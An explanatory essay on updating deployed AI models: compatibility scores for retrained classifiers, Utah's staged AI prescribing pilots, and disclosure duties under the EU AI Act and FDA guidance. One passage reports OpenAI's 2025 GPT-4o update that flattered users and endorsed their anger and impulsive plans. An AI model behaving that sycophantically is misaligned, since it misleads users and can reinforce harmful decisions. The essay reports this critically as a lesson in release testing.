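Suppose a repaired photo classifier gets 3% of day photos and 5% of night photos wrong. If 40% of the photos are taken at night, its accuracy in use rises from 83.3% to 96.2%. But its day errors have almost tripled, so users who still follow the old message earn 2.04 cents a photo instead of 2.27. They earn 3.24 cents once they learn that they can accept night labels too, so the owner has to change the message along with the model.

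Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with the assembly-line game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Halfway through 150 rounds, they replaced the AI adviser Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, with a version that was right 85% of the time. In one group, the new version made no new kinds of error; for example, it failed only on small blue squares where the old one had failed on all blue squares. These players did better than players whose Marvin had not changed. In another group, the new version failed on objects that the old one had handled well. Those players did worse than players with no update, even though their adviser was now more accurate.

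The researchers propose a compatibility score, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{inputs both models get right}}{\text{inputs the old model gets right}}$$

If the old photo classifier got 950 photos right and the new one gets 931 of those right, the score is 98%. The 19 photos that the new classifier gets wrong are the ones to look at, especially if they all come from a condition in which users have learned to trust the classifier.

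The researchers also retrained models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, and report scores as low as 0.40 for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They interpret this to mean that the new model makes errors on 60% of the cases the old model got right, which is hard to believe because the new model was better at ranking patients by risk. Elsewhere they write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, which doesn't follow from the formula, so the reported scores may use a different definition. The experiment with players doesn't depend on these scores.

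A developer can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during retraining for every example that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, this improved compatibility at first with little loss of accuracy, but further improvements came with larger losses. A new audit should include all the old tests and a new search for failures, and the developer should keep the previous version ready in case the update must be withdrawn.

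On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in automatic tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the test and trial results were good.

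Users' approval was a poor test here, because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks a new training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem for the same reason. It promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good, and to explain the known limitations of its updates. The testers' unease was a reason to delay and write a test for what bothered them, since a product with hundreds of millions of users can expose many people to a flaw in even three days.

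### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has been releasing medical AI in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive some state rules while a company tries out a system. The first prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, limits the AI to a fixed list of more than 170 drugs. The AI can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. If the patient's records show a more recent prescription than the one on the bottle, or the patient's answers conflict, it must pass the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

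*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a second pilot, which allows an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI can prescribe only approved topical treatments for adults, and it does not handle severe acne. Both pilots reduce review as experience grows.

| Review by a physician | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
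| Every prescription, before the patient gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10%, monthly | Weekly |

The order is sensible, since the AI works alone only after people have seen many of its decisions. But even if 250 independent cases contained no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic's list has more than 170 drugs, so 250 patients is fewer than 1.5 per drug on average, and a mistake specific to one drug could easily be missed. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a wrong renewal could do serious harm. Counting patients separately for each drug or drug class before loosening its review would give better evidence than a single total.

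The agreement lists measures of success, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the AI must reach. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but this figure does not show how serious the other cases were or whether the clinicians were right.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason to allow the first stage, provided the physicians actually review each renewal before approving it. It doesn't show whether the second stage will be safe, and the department accepts that the AI must prove consistently safe before the pilot moves on.

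According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in its first stage after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had planned to measure most of them later.

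Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. The agreement's list of disclosures doesn't include how often the AI is wrong, or for which drugs or patients. During the first stage, a physician can catch such errors before they reach the patient. By the third stage, patients who know of a reason to doubt the AI, such as an unusual combination of illnesses, would benefit from a warning that they should report it.

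The federal position is unsettled. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that technically neither federal nor state law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

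### What developers must tell users

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also explain how people should oversee the system and what input data it needs. Where appropriate, they must report how well it performs for particular groups of people.

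For a high-risk version of the photo classifier, reporting only its 95% accuracy would not be enough, because the provider knows that darkness affects it. The article is less clear about untested conditions. Fog is foreseeable even if nobody has measured its effect, so a careful provider would mention it, but the article doesn't require a list of every untested condition.

The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation or professional using the system, so a hospital would get them but a patient might not. They must be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible" to the deployer. Article 13 doesn't require the provider to show that readers make better decisions, and the experiments on warnings suggest that they may not. The duty isn't in force yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk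 systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

American law on medical devices already requires some of this. For devices that only a professional may use or order, federal rules require labelling to state the relevant hazards and precautions, so that the professional can use the device safely. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that labels describe the model's inputs and outputs, its performance, including for subgroups of patients, and its known limitations, at a reading level that suits the intended user. It also discusses testing whether users can find and understand the information. Such guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it may find it harder to get a device approved.

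Under the FDA's separate procedure for updates, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to a model, the tests each change must pass, and how users will learn about it. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the photo classifier, such a plan could require an error rate of at most 10% in each condition, a compatibility score of at least 98%, and a new message to users before any update that changes when they should accept its labels.
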